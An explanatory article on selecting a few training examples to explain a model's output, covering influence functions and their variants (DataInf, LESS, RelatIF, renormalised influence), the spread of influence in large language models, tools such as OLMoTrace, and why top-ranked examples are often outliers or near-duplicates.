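# Selecting a small set of training examples to explain a model output

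## What does it mean to explain an output with training examples?

Example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by pointing to items in the data the model learned from. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from feature-based explanation, which points to parts of the input, and model-based explanation, which works from the model itself. A training set can hold millions of items, but a reader will look at only a handful, so some rule has to pick them. The choice shapes what the reader comes to believe about the model.

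*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who has fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2, training it further on a narrower collection of online articles about recent disasters. When users ask what caused the 2023 Hawaii wildfires, the model sometimes answers "dry weather" but often repeats a conspiracy theory that blames directed-energy weapons. The developer selects the offending phrase in a visual tool, which lists the training items with the highest scores for that phrase, two by default and up to ten on request. The top item is a post on X written to spread the theory. She deletes the post, adds reliable articles about the fires and fine-tunes again, and the model then answers correctly. The paper uses this made-up scenario to illustrate its software, not to report an experiment. Even in a real experiment, making both changes at once would not isolate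 the effect of the post. Before anyone can call a document a cause of an answer, they need to decide what its score has to measure.

### From retraining to the influence function

A language model's loss on an example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's text, so a higher probability means a lower loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss over the training set. The gradient of the loss on one example has an entry for every parameter and gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the gradient with its sign reversed shows how training on that example would change them.

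The test instance is the input together with the output being explained. Its loss is measured here against the output the model actually gave, whether or not that output is true. In the simplest sense, a training example contributed to the output if the model would have been less likely to give that output without it. Leave-one-out retraining tests this directly by deleting the example, training the model again, and comparing the loss on the test instance before and after. This takes one training run per example. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ranked a pool of about 86,600 fine-tuning examples in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, which would have taken as many runs with leave-one-out retraining.

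Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut over from robust statistics. Rather than delete a training example, they give its loss a little extra weight, let the parameters settle at their new optimum, and ask how fast the loss on the test instance changes as that weight grows from zero. The answer has a closed form:

I(train, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

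The factor on the right, ∇L(train), is the gradient of the loss on the training example and represents the push that this example exerts on the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse damps the push in directions where moving would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the training set, and lets it through where the increase would be small. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points. The factor on the left, ∇L(test)ᵀ, converts the resulting movement into a change in the loss on the test instance. The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient.

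A two-parameter model shows the effect of H. Suppose the test instance has gradient (1, 1) and the training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and B has gradient (0, 1). Both gradients have the same dot product with the test gradient, but A's influence is −1/4 and B's is −1, because the other training data constrain the first parameter more than the second.

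Removing an example from a training set of n items amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so removal changes the test loss by about −I/n. A negative score therefore marks an example whose removal would raise the loss. In this convention negative means helpful, and Schoenegger and Roth define four orderings on the basis of it:

| Label | Influence score | Estimated effect of removal on the test loss |
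|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | most negative | largest rise |
| Most harmful | most positive | largest fall |
| Most influential | largest absolute value | largest change in either direction |
| Least influential | smallest absolute value | smallest change |

"Helpful" means helpful to the output, so the conspiracy post in the wildfire case counts as a helpful example. The label also depends on which answer is used to measure the loss. In one case study, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They altered the training set so that it included only four children under ten, three of whom were readmitted, and the model then made errors on many children in the test data. For one such child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. Koh and Liang measured the loss against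 the correct answer, which made the three readmitted children harmful and the fourth helpful. The labels would have been reversed if they had explained the model's answer instead.

Authors also disagree about whether a positive score means support for the output. It does in Lee and colleagues' tool, and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) likewise gives a positive score to an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence. Anyone comparing rankings across papers has to check the sign convention first, since a mistake makes the most helpful examples look like the most harmful.

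### Three ways to rank the training data

The formula is hard to use on a language model because H has a row and a column for every parameter. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the calculation practical for models tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to the layers. It first replaces H, layer by layer, with an average of matrices built from the gradients of individual training examples, plus a small damping constant that guarantees an inverse. The exact method would invert this average, but DataInf inverts each example's matrix, using a simple closed form, and then averages the inverses. The resulting score, which keeps Koh and Liang's sign, is the negative dot product of the two gradients (their plain overlap), corrected for the part of that overlap that lies along the gradients of other training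 examples. The bound on the error from averaging the inverses grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, which is why the method suits small LoRA layers. On RoBERTa, a language model small enough to allow the exact calculation, DataInf tracked the exact scores better than a plain gradient dot product did.

LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) drops the Hessian altogether. It was designed to pick fine-tuning data for a target skill, not to explain outputs. The method starts from the effect of a single training step. If the model takes a step on example z, the loss on another example z′ falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients, so examples whose gradients point the same way as the test instance's would lower its loss. To adapt this idea to language models, LESS replaces the raw training gradient with the update that the Adam optimiser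 would make, and compares only directions, by cosine similarity. Without cosine similarity, short texts would fill the top of the ranking, because the gradient of a text is an average over its tokens (words or pieces of words) and tends to shrink as the text gets longer. LESS also works on LoRA parameters, which are less than 2% of the total in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion, and compresses the gradients further by random projection. A high score means that an example is helpful, so the sign has to be reversed to fit the table above. The original method adds up scores from several checkpoints (saved stages of training), whereas Schoenegger and Roth set out to estimate influence at the final state of the model.

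BM25 is a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. Schoenegger and Roth use it as a baseline, with the test instance as the query. It uses neither gradients nor a model, so a document can rank first without having changed the model at all. Its scores are also strictly positive, so they cannot separate helpful examples from harmful ones. Training examples can also influence an output without resembling the test instance. When Koh and Liang traced how an image classifier recognised a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs.

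### Which "without it" do the scores estimate?

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached a unique optimum. Neural networks have many optima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Researchers often found that influence scores for such networks matched leave-one-out retraining poorly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch to the retraining side of the comparison. A retrained network can reach a different optimum for reasons that have little to do with the deleted example. If the original run stopped early, further training also improves the fit to all the other data, and that improvement gets counted as an effect of the deletion.

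They proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function, which Schoenegger and Roth call prediction-constrained influence. Start from the trained parameters θˢ and look for the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises drift from the original model's predictions on the training data, using a Bregman divergence D to measure the distance between predictions. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the example z, as if the model were unlearning it. The last term keeps the parameters close to their original values. The minimiser is the original model with the effect of z removed and as little else changed as possible.

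Bae and his co-authors tested the idea on five small image models trained to read handwritten digits, deleting random training examples one at a time. The correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss after retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Against the prediction-constrained measure, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Rank correlations, which matter more when the scores are used only to rank examples, were lower for some models, with a minimum of 0.52. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the same interpretation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It validated its estimates against the prediction-constrained measure but left open how well that measure captures what happens in training. The interpretation has since become common. *Steering by Influence* (2026)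 treats the damped formula as the exact influence for this other target, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the interpretation as a remedy for the original form's poor practical performance.

For explanation, the substitution seems to be an improvement. The user wants to know about one output of one existing model, and a retrained network that behaves differently overall is a different model whose outputs have their own causes. Schoenegger and Roth similarly argue that an explanation of a single output holds only while the model stays close to its original prediction. However, a prediction-constrained score can't tell the user whether the company's next model would still repeat the conspiracy theory if the post were left out of the data, because that question is about retraining.

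### Estimating, selecting, presenting

Estimation, the step covered so far, gives each training example a score. Two more steps turn those scores into an explanation. Selection picks k examples, where k is the budget, and presentation determines what the reader sees of them. Schoenegger and Roth study budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 25. Lee and colleagues' tool estimates scores with a modified DataInf that takes the median over several checkpoints, then selects the examples at the two ends of the ranking. Its presentation is much more elaborate, with a list of keywords, a histogram of all the scores, and the opening words of each example, which expand into the full text.

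Treating the steps as one makes failures hard to trace. When the developer in the wildfire story looks up the answer "dry weather", most of the examples shown have little to do with the Hawaii fires, so she concludes that the training data lack good articles on the subject. She may be right, but poor estimates would produce the same result, and so would a sound ranking that happens to put outliers or near-duplicates at the top. Schoenegger and Roth observe that existing evaluations either check the raw estimates or test the finished system with users, and that a system can seem helpful to users even if the chosen examples are uninformative.

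### Support and removal

Whether a selection is good also depends on its purpose. One aim is to show examples that support the output, so that a reader can see what kind of material the model drew on. This is the aim that Schoenegger and Roth adopt. Another is to find the examples whose removal would change the output, which is what a developer needs when she wants the conspiracy theory gone. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, state the removal problem formally: among all sets S of at most k training examples, find the one that maximises

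φ(θ₋S) − φ(θ)

where θ₋S stands for the parameters after training without S, and φ for any quantity of interest, such as the model's prediction on the test instance.

The two aims can call for different sets of examples, even when both are chosen from the same scores. Suppose the training data held ten copies of the post on X. A reader who wants to know where the answer came from needs to see only one, which leaves four places in a set of five for other examples. A developer who wants to change the answer may have to delete all ten, because the model can still learn the claim from any copy that remains. A removal set can be tested by retraining without it, though this takes extra compute. There is no comparable test for support that everyone accepts. One proposal is Schoenegger and Roth's selection relevance score, which compares the gradients of the chosen examples with that of the test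 instance.

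## How much of the influence on an output can a few examples carry?

A set of ten training examples can account for an output only if those ten carry much of the influence on it. This might be true when the model is reproducing a poem that appeared on a single web page. For a paragraph of everyday advice, the influence could be spread across millions of pages, each with little effect. A better selection rule can't solve this problem, because it only decides which ten examples the reader sees.

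### The first measurements on large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues measured how influence is spread across training sequences in four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They scored more than 5 million 512-token sequences of pretraining text, the broad text a model learns from before any fine-tuning, for their influence on each test instance. For most test instances, the top 500 scores followed a power law, dropping quickly over the first few ranks and then flattening out. A few sequences therefore scored well above a very long tail of weaker ones.

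On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences (50,000 out of 5 million) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the test instance. (Positive means helpful, the reverse of Koh and Liang's sign.) Grosse and his co-authors call the measure very crude and suspect that it understates the concentration. If many sequences raise or lower the probability more or less at random, their effects largely cancel, but a sum of only the positive scores still counts all the increases, inflating the total.

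The absolute size of the scores is easier to interpret. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence in the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole output by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For the eight test instances that the paper plots, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1, a rise of about 10% in probability. In another example, an AI assistant advises a user against having its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules trade favours. The most influential sequence shown for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126.

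Suppose a model gave each token in a 50-token output a probability of one half. The output's negative log-probability would be about 35. If their effects added up, ten training sequences with scores of 0.1 would together contribute only 1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the outputs they examined came from the collective contributions of many training sequences.

### Facts and reasoning

A year later, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether the spread of influence depends on the kind of question. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and simple linear equations. Because a worked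 solution is longer than a factual answer, the team divided each influence score by the output's information content (its negative log-probability).

On this scale, documents at a given rank usually had more influence on a factual answer than on a piece of reasoning. Their influence also varied more between factual questions than between reasoning questions. Ruis and her co-authors infer that factual answers depend more on specific, infrequent documents, which a random sample may or may not contain.

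However, the top-ranked documents held a slightly larger share of the influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The team fitted a straight line to log influence against log rank over the top 500 documents, where a steeper slope means that more of the influence sits at the top. For the larger model, the average slopes were −0.36 (answered correctly) and −0.38 (answered incorrectly) on reasoning questions, and −0.32 and −0.34 on factual ones. The paper suggests that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorising it, which would spread the influence over many documents.

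There is reason to doubt this difference, which was weaker in the smaller model and disappeared when Ruis and colleagues compared all the questions. The steepest slope, −0.45, belonged to a question about the line through two points, and the top-ranked document for that question was a web page about a lunar eclipse seen from the Phoenix Islands in 1946. They suggest that noise in the scores may explain this. For both kinds of question, the influence is widely dispersed, with the top 5% of positively scored documents holding about 20% of the positive influence. If half of the 5 million documents had positive scores, that top 5% would be 125,000 documents.

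Sampling is the main weakness of both studies. If an answer depended on one page, a sample could easily miss that page, and the influence would then look more evenly spread than it was. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for their reasoning questions, because the sample contained documents with answers to many of the reasoning steps, and those documents did not rank high. The problem is more serious for obscure facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. Both studies also left out the influence of fine-tuning data, so their figures may not apply to a fine-tuning set like the one Schoenegger and Roth ranked.

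### What a power law leaves for the top ten

Neither paper reports the share held by the first ten documents, but an invented example gives a sense of it. Suppose that a million documents all have positive influence on an output, and that the influence of the document at rank r is proportional to r⁻ˢ. The share held by the top ten is then

(1⁻ˢ + 2⁻ˢ + … + 10⁻ˢ) / (1⁻ˢ + 2⁻ˢ + … + 1,000,000⁻ˢ)

With s = 1 this is 2.93 / 14.39, or about 20%. With s = 0.35 it is 6.08 / 12,219, or about 0.05%.

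| Exponent s | Top 10 | Top 1% (10,000 documents) | Top 5% (50,000 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 68% | 79% |

The lower exponent is close to the slopes that Ruis and colleagues found. The higher one is a little steeper than anything in the earlier study. Grosse and colleagues give their exponents in another form, which describes how rare large scores are. If we read those exponents in the way that fits their remarks about infinite variance, their three most concentrated test instances convert to s values of about 0.91, 0.78 and 0.64, and the rest to 0.5 or less.

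The measured shares fall between the two rows of the table. In this million-document example, if the top 1% of documents hold 12% of the influence, the power law puts the top ten's share at about 0.4%, rising to about 11% if the top 1% hold 52%. These are extrapolations, since real rankings need not follow one power law throughout. Still, they suggest that ten documents would usually hold a small minority of the positive influence, and a longer tail would reduce their share further.

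### What happens when the relevant documents are gone

All of these figures are estimates from gradients. More recent work tests more directly how outputs depend on training data, by changing the data and training models on the result, though it does this for groups of documents rather than single ones.

*Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed pretraining documents relevant to particular facts. Adding them consistently helped models learn the facts, and removing them consistently hindered learning but did not always prevent it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for 50 facts. Retraining without any of the documents that annotators had marked as supporting one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points compared with a retrained control. If a model can often get a fact right without any of its labelled evidence, showing a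 few of those documents can hardly explain the answer fully.

The effect of removing training text depends on what the model has to learn. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained on full data with models trained on filtered data. On 601 factual test items, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 10.0% at the training budget where the gap was widest. At the same budget, accuracy on a grammatical test of where words such as "ever" may appear fell only from 74.6% to 70.9%. Accuracy on the factual items therefore depended heavily on an identifiable body of text, but neither result implies that a handful of documents would have been enough.

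### A working tool with a display limit

A tool for the public has to show something, however thinly the influence is spread. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), traces the outputs of the institute's OLMo models back to their full training data, which for the largest of them comes to 3.2 billion documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the procedure:

1. The system finds every stretch of the output that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match may not run past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half.
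2. It keeps the matches whose words are jointly the least common, which favours long and unusual phrases. The number it keeps is 5% of the output's length in tokens.
3. For each remaining match it retrieves up to ten snippets from training documents. If more than ten exist, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the output together as the query, and colours them by three levels of relevance.

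An average output in the team's tests had 458 tokens, which gives 23 matches. Each match is limited to ten snippets, so there can be up to 230 before merging, and the reader gets a long list with the most relevant documents at the top. The whole search took about four and a half seconds.

None of these steps measures influence. Liu and colleagues chose word overlap on the heuristic that overlapping documents are likely to be influential, because influence functions require too much computation for trillions of tokens. They warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. When OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool can show ten documents containing those words. The model might have learned the fact from any of them, from other copies that the random draw left out, or from pages that worded it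 differently. The team evaluated the documents' topical relevance, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 3. The first document listed averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

Exact matching can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

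The experiment on 50 facts also gives some evidence against the heuristic itself. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that BM25 retrieved 76% of the documents that annotators had marked as support. Yet retraining without all the documents BM25 selected lowered accuracy by 15 points, less than retraining without the same number chosen by any of three gradient-based methods. Those methods' top-ranked documents included some that taught the general pattern of an answer, not just the evidence for one fact. BM25 search differs from OLMoTrace's exact matching, but both find text that resembles the output, and in this experiment resemblance was a poor guide to which documents most affected the retrained model's accuracy.

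### Examples as illustrations

Even if no ten documents carry most of the influence, a selection can show what kinds of material contributed. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the influence scores of all 5 million documents for one slope question had an average correlation of 0.32 with those for another in the smaller model, compared with 0.06 between factual questions. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A reader who sees one of these documents learns that texts demonstrating the procedure helped produce the output, though that document's own contribution may be tiny.

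Factual answers are harder to illustrate, because the reader will probably look for a document that states the fact. Ruis and colleagues found such a document in the top 500 for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. A display of ten documents would presumably include one less often, and its absence would not show that the model had made the answer up.

Even as an illustration, a single example can mislead. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence in an answer owes more to training text about the subject of the question or to text that expresses confidence. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the single most influential example for each question pointed to confidence-related text, but the average scores of the top ten examples of each kind pointed to text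 about the subject. A reader shown only the first example would have got the wrong idea of the examples ranked below it, so a selection meant as an illustration also has to represent the candidates it leaves out.

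## Why do the highest-ranked examples often make a poor set?

Top-ranked selection takes the k examples with the highest scores and ignores everything else, including how the examples relate to one another. Schoenegger and Roth give two reasons to expect poor sets from this rule. Some training examples rank high for almost any output, and they crowd out examples that are specific to the output being explained. The top examples also tend to repeat one another, so a reader may learn little from the second or third after seeing the first.

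### Examples that rank high for everything

An influence score depends on how far a training example moves the parameters and how well the direction of that movement matches the test instance. An example that moves the parameters a long way can therefore rank at the top despite a poor match. In a simple case, H is the identity, so influence is the dot product of the training and test gradients. We drop the minus sign so that a higher score means more helpful. The test instance has gradient (1, 0.2).

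| Training example | Gradient | Product with test gradient | Length of gradient | Product divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 12) | 7.4 | 13 | 0.57 |
| B | (1, 0.1) | 1.02 | 1.005 | 1.01 |
| C | (1, 0.12) | 1.024 | 1.007 | 1.02 |

A's score is seven times the next highest, although its gradient points mainly along the second parameter and the test gradient points mainly along the first. A would outrank B and C for any test instance whose gradient has two positive entries.

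Long gradients usually belong to examples that the model still gets wrong after training. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed in *RelatIF* that the examples with the highest influence are often outliers or mislabelled items, a pattern long known in robust statistics. They measured the resulting overlap on two image classifiers, a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a small neural network trained on photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). For each classifier, they used influence functions to find the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. These 50,000 selections included only 4,984 different digits for the first classifier and 4,869 different photographs for the second. On average, the classifiers gave these digits a probability of 0.27 and these photographs 0.51, so many were examples they had failed to learn.

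Sui, Wu and Sanner reported an extreme case in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021). They examined representer points, a method that writes a prediction as a sum over training examples, each contributing a fixed weight times its similarity to the test input. Four different test images that the model put in the same class received the same three training images, in the same order. The weights, which depend on each training example's own loss, outweighed the small differences between the test images.

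Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, proposed three ways to measure how often examples recur:

- Popularity is the probability that a given training example appears in the explanation of a randomly chosen test instance.
- The active domain is the number of different training examples that a method ever uses.
- Explanation overlap compares the explanations of two random test instances, dividing the number of examples they share by the number that appear in either.

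These measures were applied to a classifier that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. With five examples per explanation, influence functions had an average overlap of 0.14. Two explanations sharing one example would score 1/9, or 0.11, so a typical pair shared a little more than one. The most popular examples usually had high loss. Under three of the four methods tested, the two most popular images were so ambiguous that even a person would struggle to classify them.

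Nematov and his co-authors suggest calculating active domain by dividing the count of different examples by the size of the training set, but they presumably divided by the number of places to fill in the explanations. Their reported values for influence functions fall from 0.095 to 0.040 as explanations grow from two examples to ten, and the count itself can't shrink when explanations get longer. Methods should still be comparable at a given length. At five examples, influence functions scored 0.059 and RelatIF, Barshan and colleagues' corrected method, scored 0.22.

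### Dividing by an example's overall effect

Unlike the ordinary influence function, RelatIF (short for relative influence) finds the training example whose reweighting would change the test loss the most if the model may change only by a small fixed amount.

Suppose we change one example's weight by ε. The test loss then changes by about I(train, test) · ε, and the parameters move a distance of about ‖H⁻¹∇L(train)‖ · |ε|. If that distance may not exceed δ, the largest change in weight we can make is δ / ‖H⁻¹∇L(train)‖. Multiplying this by the influence gives the largest change in test loss that the example can cause within the limit. Since δ is the same for every example, it has no effect on the ranking, which leaves the first corrected score:

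I(train, test) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(train)‖

The second score limits the change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters. Here the limit applies to the expected squared change in loss, averaged over outputs drawn from the model itself. The divisor becomes the square root of the example's self-influence, meaning its influence on its own loss:

I(train, test) / √|I(train, train)|

Both scores amount to cosine similarities, which compare directions and ignore length. The second score measures angles in a space stretched by the curvature of the loss. When H is the identity, both divisors equal the length of the training gradient, so the last column of the table shows either score, and A drops from first place to last.

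In Barshan and colleagues' experiments, the correction greatly reduced the overlap. The first score filled 50,000 places with 29,317 different images in the digit test and 26,381 in the photograph test, and the second score chose slightly more different images. The model gave the chosen examples an average probability above 0.9 in every case.

The team also retrained the digit classifier without each method's top example for each of 100 test images. Removing influence functions' choice raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average (standard error 0.0023), compared with 0.0084 (standard error 0.0027) for RelatIF's first corrected score, a small difference relative to the standard errors. The effects on the rest of the model differed much more. Removing influence functions' choices shifted the parameters by 0.039 and changed the loss across the training set by 0.879, compared with 0.004 and 0.080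 for RelatIF's. RelatIF's examples thus had about four-fifths of the effect on the output being explained and about a tenth of the effect on everything else. A simple baseline, the nearest training image, had less than half of influence functions' effect on the test loss. This is good evidence because it comes from real retraining, but the classifier is a logistic regression, the kind of model for which influence estimates work best.

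A third model, trained to guess a surname's language of origin, correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six examples that influence functions ranked as most helpful were Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese, such as Tokovoi, Bakai and Jugai. RelatIF's top six were Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov, which suggest that the model chose Russian because of the ending "-kov".

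### Why well-learned examples rank low

The same bias also pushes relevant examples down the ranking. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the product of how the loss changes with the model's output and how the output changes with the parameters. The first factor shrinks as the model learns the example. Suppose a two-class model with the usual logistic loss gives one example's correct label a probability of 0.2 and another's a probability of 0.99. The factor then has size 0.8 for the first example and 0.01 for the second. This eighty-fold difference lowers the second example's score relative to the first's, however relevant the second example is.

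Hammoudeh and Lowd built an easy test of whether influence estimators rank the responsible examples highest. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes, and trained 30 networks on the mixture. These networks always classified new handwritten zeros as "airplane", while networks trained without the zeros classified them close to chance, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four standard estimators consistently put zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions put frogs at the top. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the losses on them were often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs.

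The remedy, which they call renormalised influence, rescales each gradient in the formula to length one. The top five examples were then consistently zeros for every estimator. The method takes less computation than RelatIF, which has to apply the inverse Hessian to each training gradient before measuring its length, and it works with estimators other than influence functions. It also helped on ordinary data. When they removed the top-ranked share of a training set and retrained, the renormalised rankings led to at least as many errors on the chosen test image as the original ones, at every share they tried.

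Even then, a few layers can dominate the comparison. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the gradient's length. So they also tried normalising each layer separately, which gave the best results in most of the removal tests.

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared the scores by a different standard, whether the top example would look sensible to a user. Their first test requires the top example to have the same class as the model's prediction. For the second, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test instance. If "cat" and "frog" are merged into one class, a frog offered to explain the classification of a cat would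 pass the first test but fail the second. The success rates below are averages over image, text and tabular datasets.

| Score | Same class | Same original class within a merged one |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| RelatIF (second score) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.75 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the score is divided by gradient length, so the gap is the effect of normalising. Hanawa and colleagues found that examples with very long gradients were rare in the training data, but that ranking by the unnormalised score selected almost nothing else. An example with a very long gradient can outscore a much better match even if its cosine is only slightly above zero.

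They recommend the gradient cosine based on these results. However, its near-perfect score in the first column is partly a result of its formula. For logistic regression, the gradient cosine is the cosine between the two inputs multiplied by the cosine between the model's two errors, and the second cosine is never negative when the labels agree. The tests also favour examples that look plausible over those that influenced the output. For instance, the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's classifier recognise a fish would fail the first test.

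### When the outlier is the right answer

Sometimes a model gives an output because of an outlier. In *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability*, Nematov (2024) describes a wrong prediction caused by mislabelled training items. Someone investigating that error needs to see those items, which are likely to have high loss. The investigator of Koh and Liang's hospital data also needed to find unusual cases, in this instance four young children.

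RelatIF can work against a search for mislabelled training items. People debugging data often rank the training set by self-influence to find these items. In three tests where Sui and colleagues flipped 20% to 30% of the labels, checking items in this order found the errors almost as fast as the team's own method, which clearly beat checking at random. But the second corrected score divides by the square root of self-influence, so RelatIF gives a large penalty to items that rank high in this search.

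Marking down training examples with high loss can exclude the ones that reveal why a model made a prediction. Nematov and colleagues tested this by changing the labels in a dataset of text messages to follow an invented rule, for example that every message in French is spam, and confirming that the model had learned it. They then used influence functions and RelatIF to select training examples that explained the model's predictions for new messages covered by the rule. The rule also covered 76% to 82% of the examples selected by influence functions, depending on how many were shown, but only 20% to 30% of those selected by RelatIF. Examples counted as covered whether or not their labels followed the rule. The messages that revealed the rule had high loss because the invented labels conflicted with the rest of the data, so RelatIF marked them down.

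Dividing by length can exclude an outlier even when it is relevant. Suppose the toy example also had a mislabelled item D with gradient (10, 1). This gradient points in exactly the same direction as B's but is ten times as long, giving a raw product of 10.2. After dividing by length, B and D both score 1.01. In a real training set, hundreds of ordinary examples might score slightly higher on direction alone, and D would fall out of the top five despite having a much larger effect than any of them.

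Barshan and her co-authors accept that the right choice depends on the user. They designed RelatIF for end users, who may lose trust in a model if they see the same odd example for several unrelated inputs. They suggest that a data scientist with spurious items in the training set may want to see both lists. That seems right, though they did not test the claim about trust with users. The number of outputs an example ranks high for could help to tell the two kinds of outlier apart. An unusual example that ranks high for one output and few others is probably relevant to that output, whereas one that ranks high for thousands explains little about any of them.

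### Near-duplicates at the top

With a budget of two, the raw scores in the toy example select A and C, and the normalised scores select C and B. Normalising removes the outlier, but the gradients of B and C are only about one degree apart, so a reader who has seen C learns almost nothing from B. C leaves out part of the test gradient's second entry. A training example with gradient (0, 1) would supply the missing part, but it would score only 0.2 under either rule and rank last.

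Any method that scores examples one at a time can produce a redundant set. Identical examples have identical gradients and therefore identical scores, so copies of the top-ranked document come directly after it. Examples that are not copies can also be similar to each other if they all match the test instance closely. Two gradients that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the test gradient must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. If each has a cosine of only 0.7 with the test gradient, their cosine with each other can be zero. So when even the best matches are moderate, redundancy among the top examples has to come from repetition in the training data.

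Hammoudeh and Lowd's explanation of the low-loss penalty suggests that normalising can make redundancy worse. Similar examples teach the model the same thing, so training on one lowers the loss on the others and shrinks their gradients. Raw scores therefore rank the whole group low, and normalising moves it back up. In the experiment with the handwritten zeros, the top five after normalising were all zeros. That is the right result for finding planted data, but one or two zeros would have been enough to explain the answer "airplane".

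RelatIF's explanation of "Vasyukov" has the same weakness. Tsayukov and Tzayukov look like two spellings of one name, as do Tsarakov and Tzarakov, so the six examples contain perhaps four different names, all illustrating the same point about the ending. The original list also had some repetition, since it included both Mihailutsa and Mikhailutsa.

Longer texts show the same pattern. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) explains why a classifier correctly marked a text message as spam. The four training messages that influence functions ranked as most influential were very similar to one another, so a user could learn from them only that similar texts had been labelled spam.

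Schoenegger and Roth also found redundancy among the highest-ranked examples for a language model. They used DataInf to estimate influence on one output of a fine-tuned OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters, then selected the five most influential documents. The selection included documents with highly similar prompts, even though they had normalised the gradients to reduce the effect of their length. AIDE, which adds a diversity term to the selection rule, chose the same five. They present this case only as an illustration, and it can't show how common the problem is.

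## Is the most influential set simply the top of the ranking?

A developer who wants to change an output needs the most influential set, the k training examples whose joint removal changes that output the most. An influence ranking scores each example as if it alone were removed, so the top k examples may not be the most influential set.

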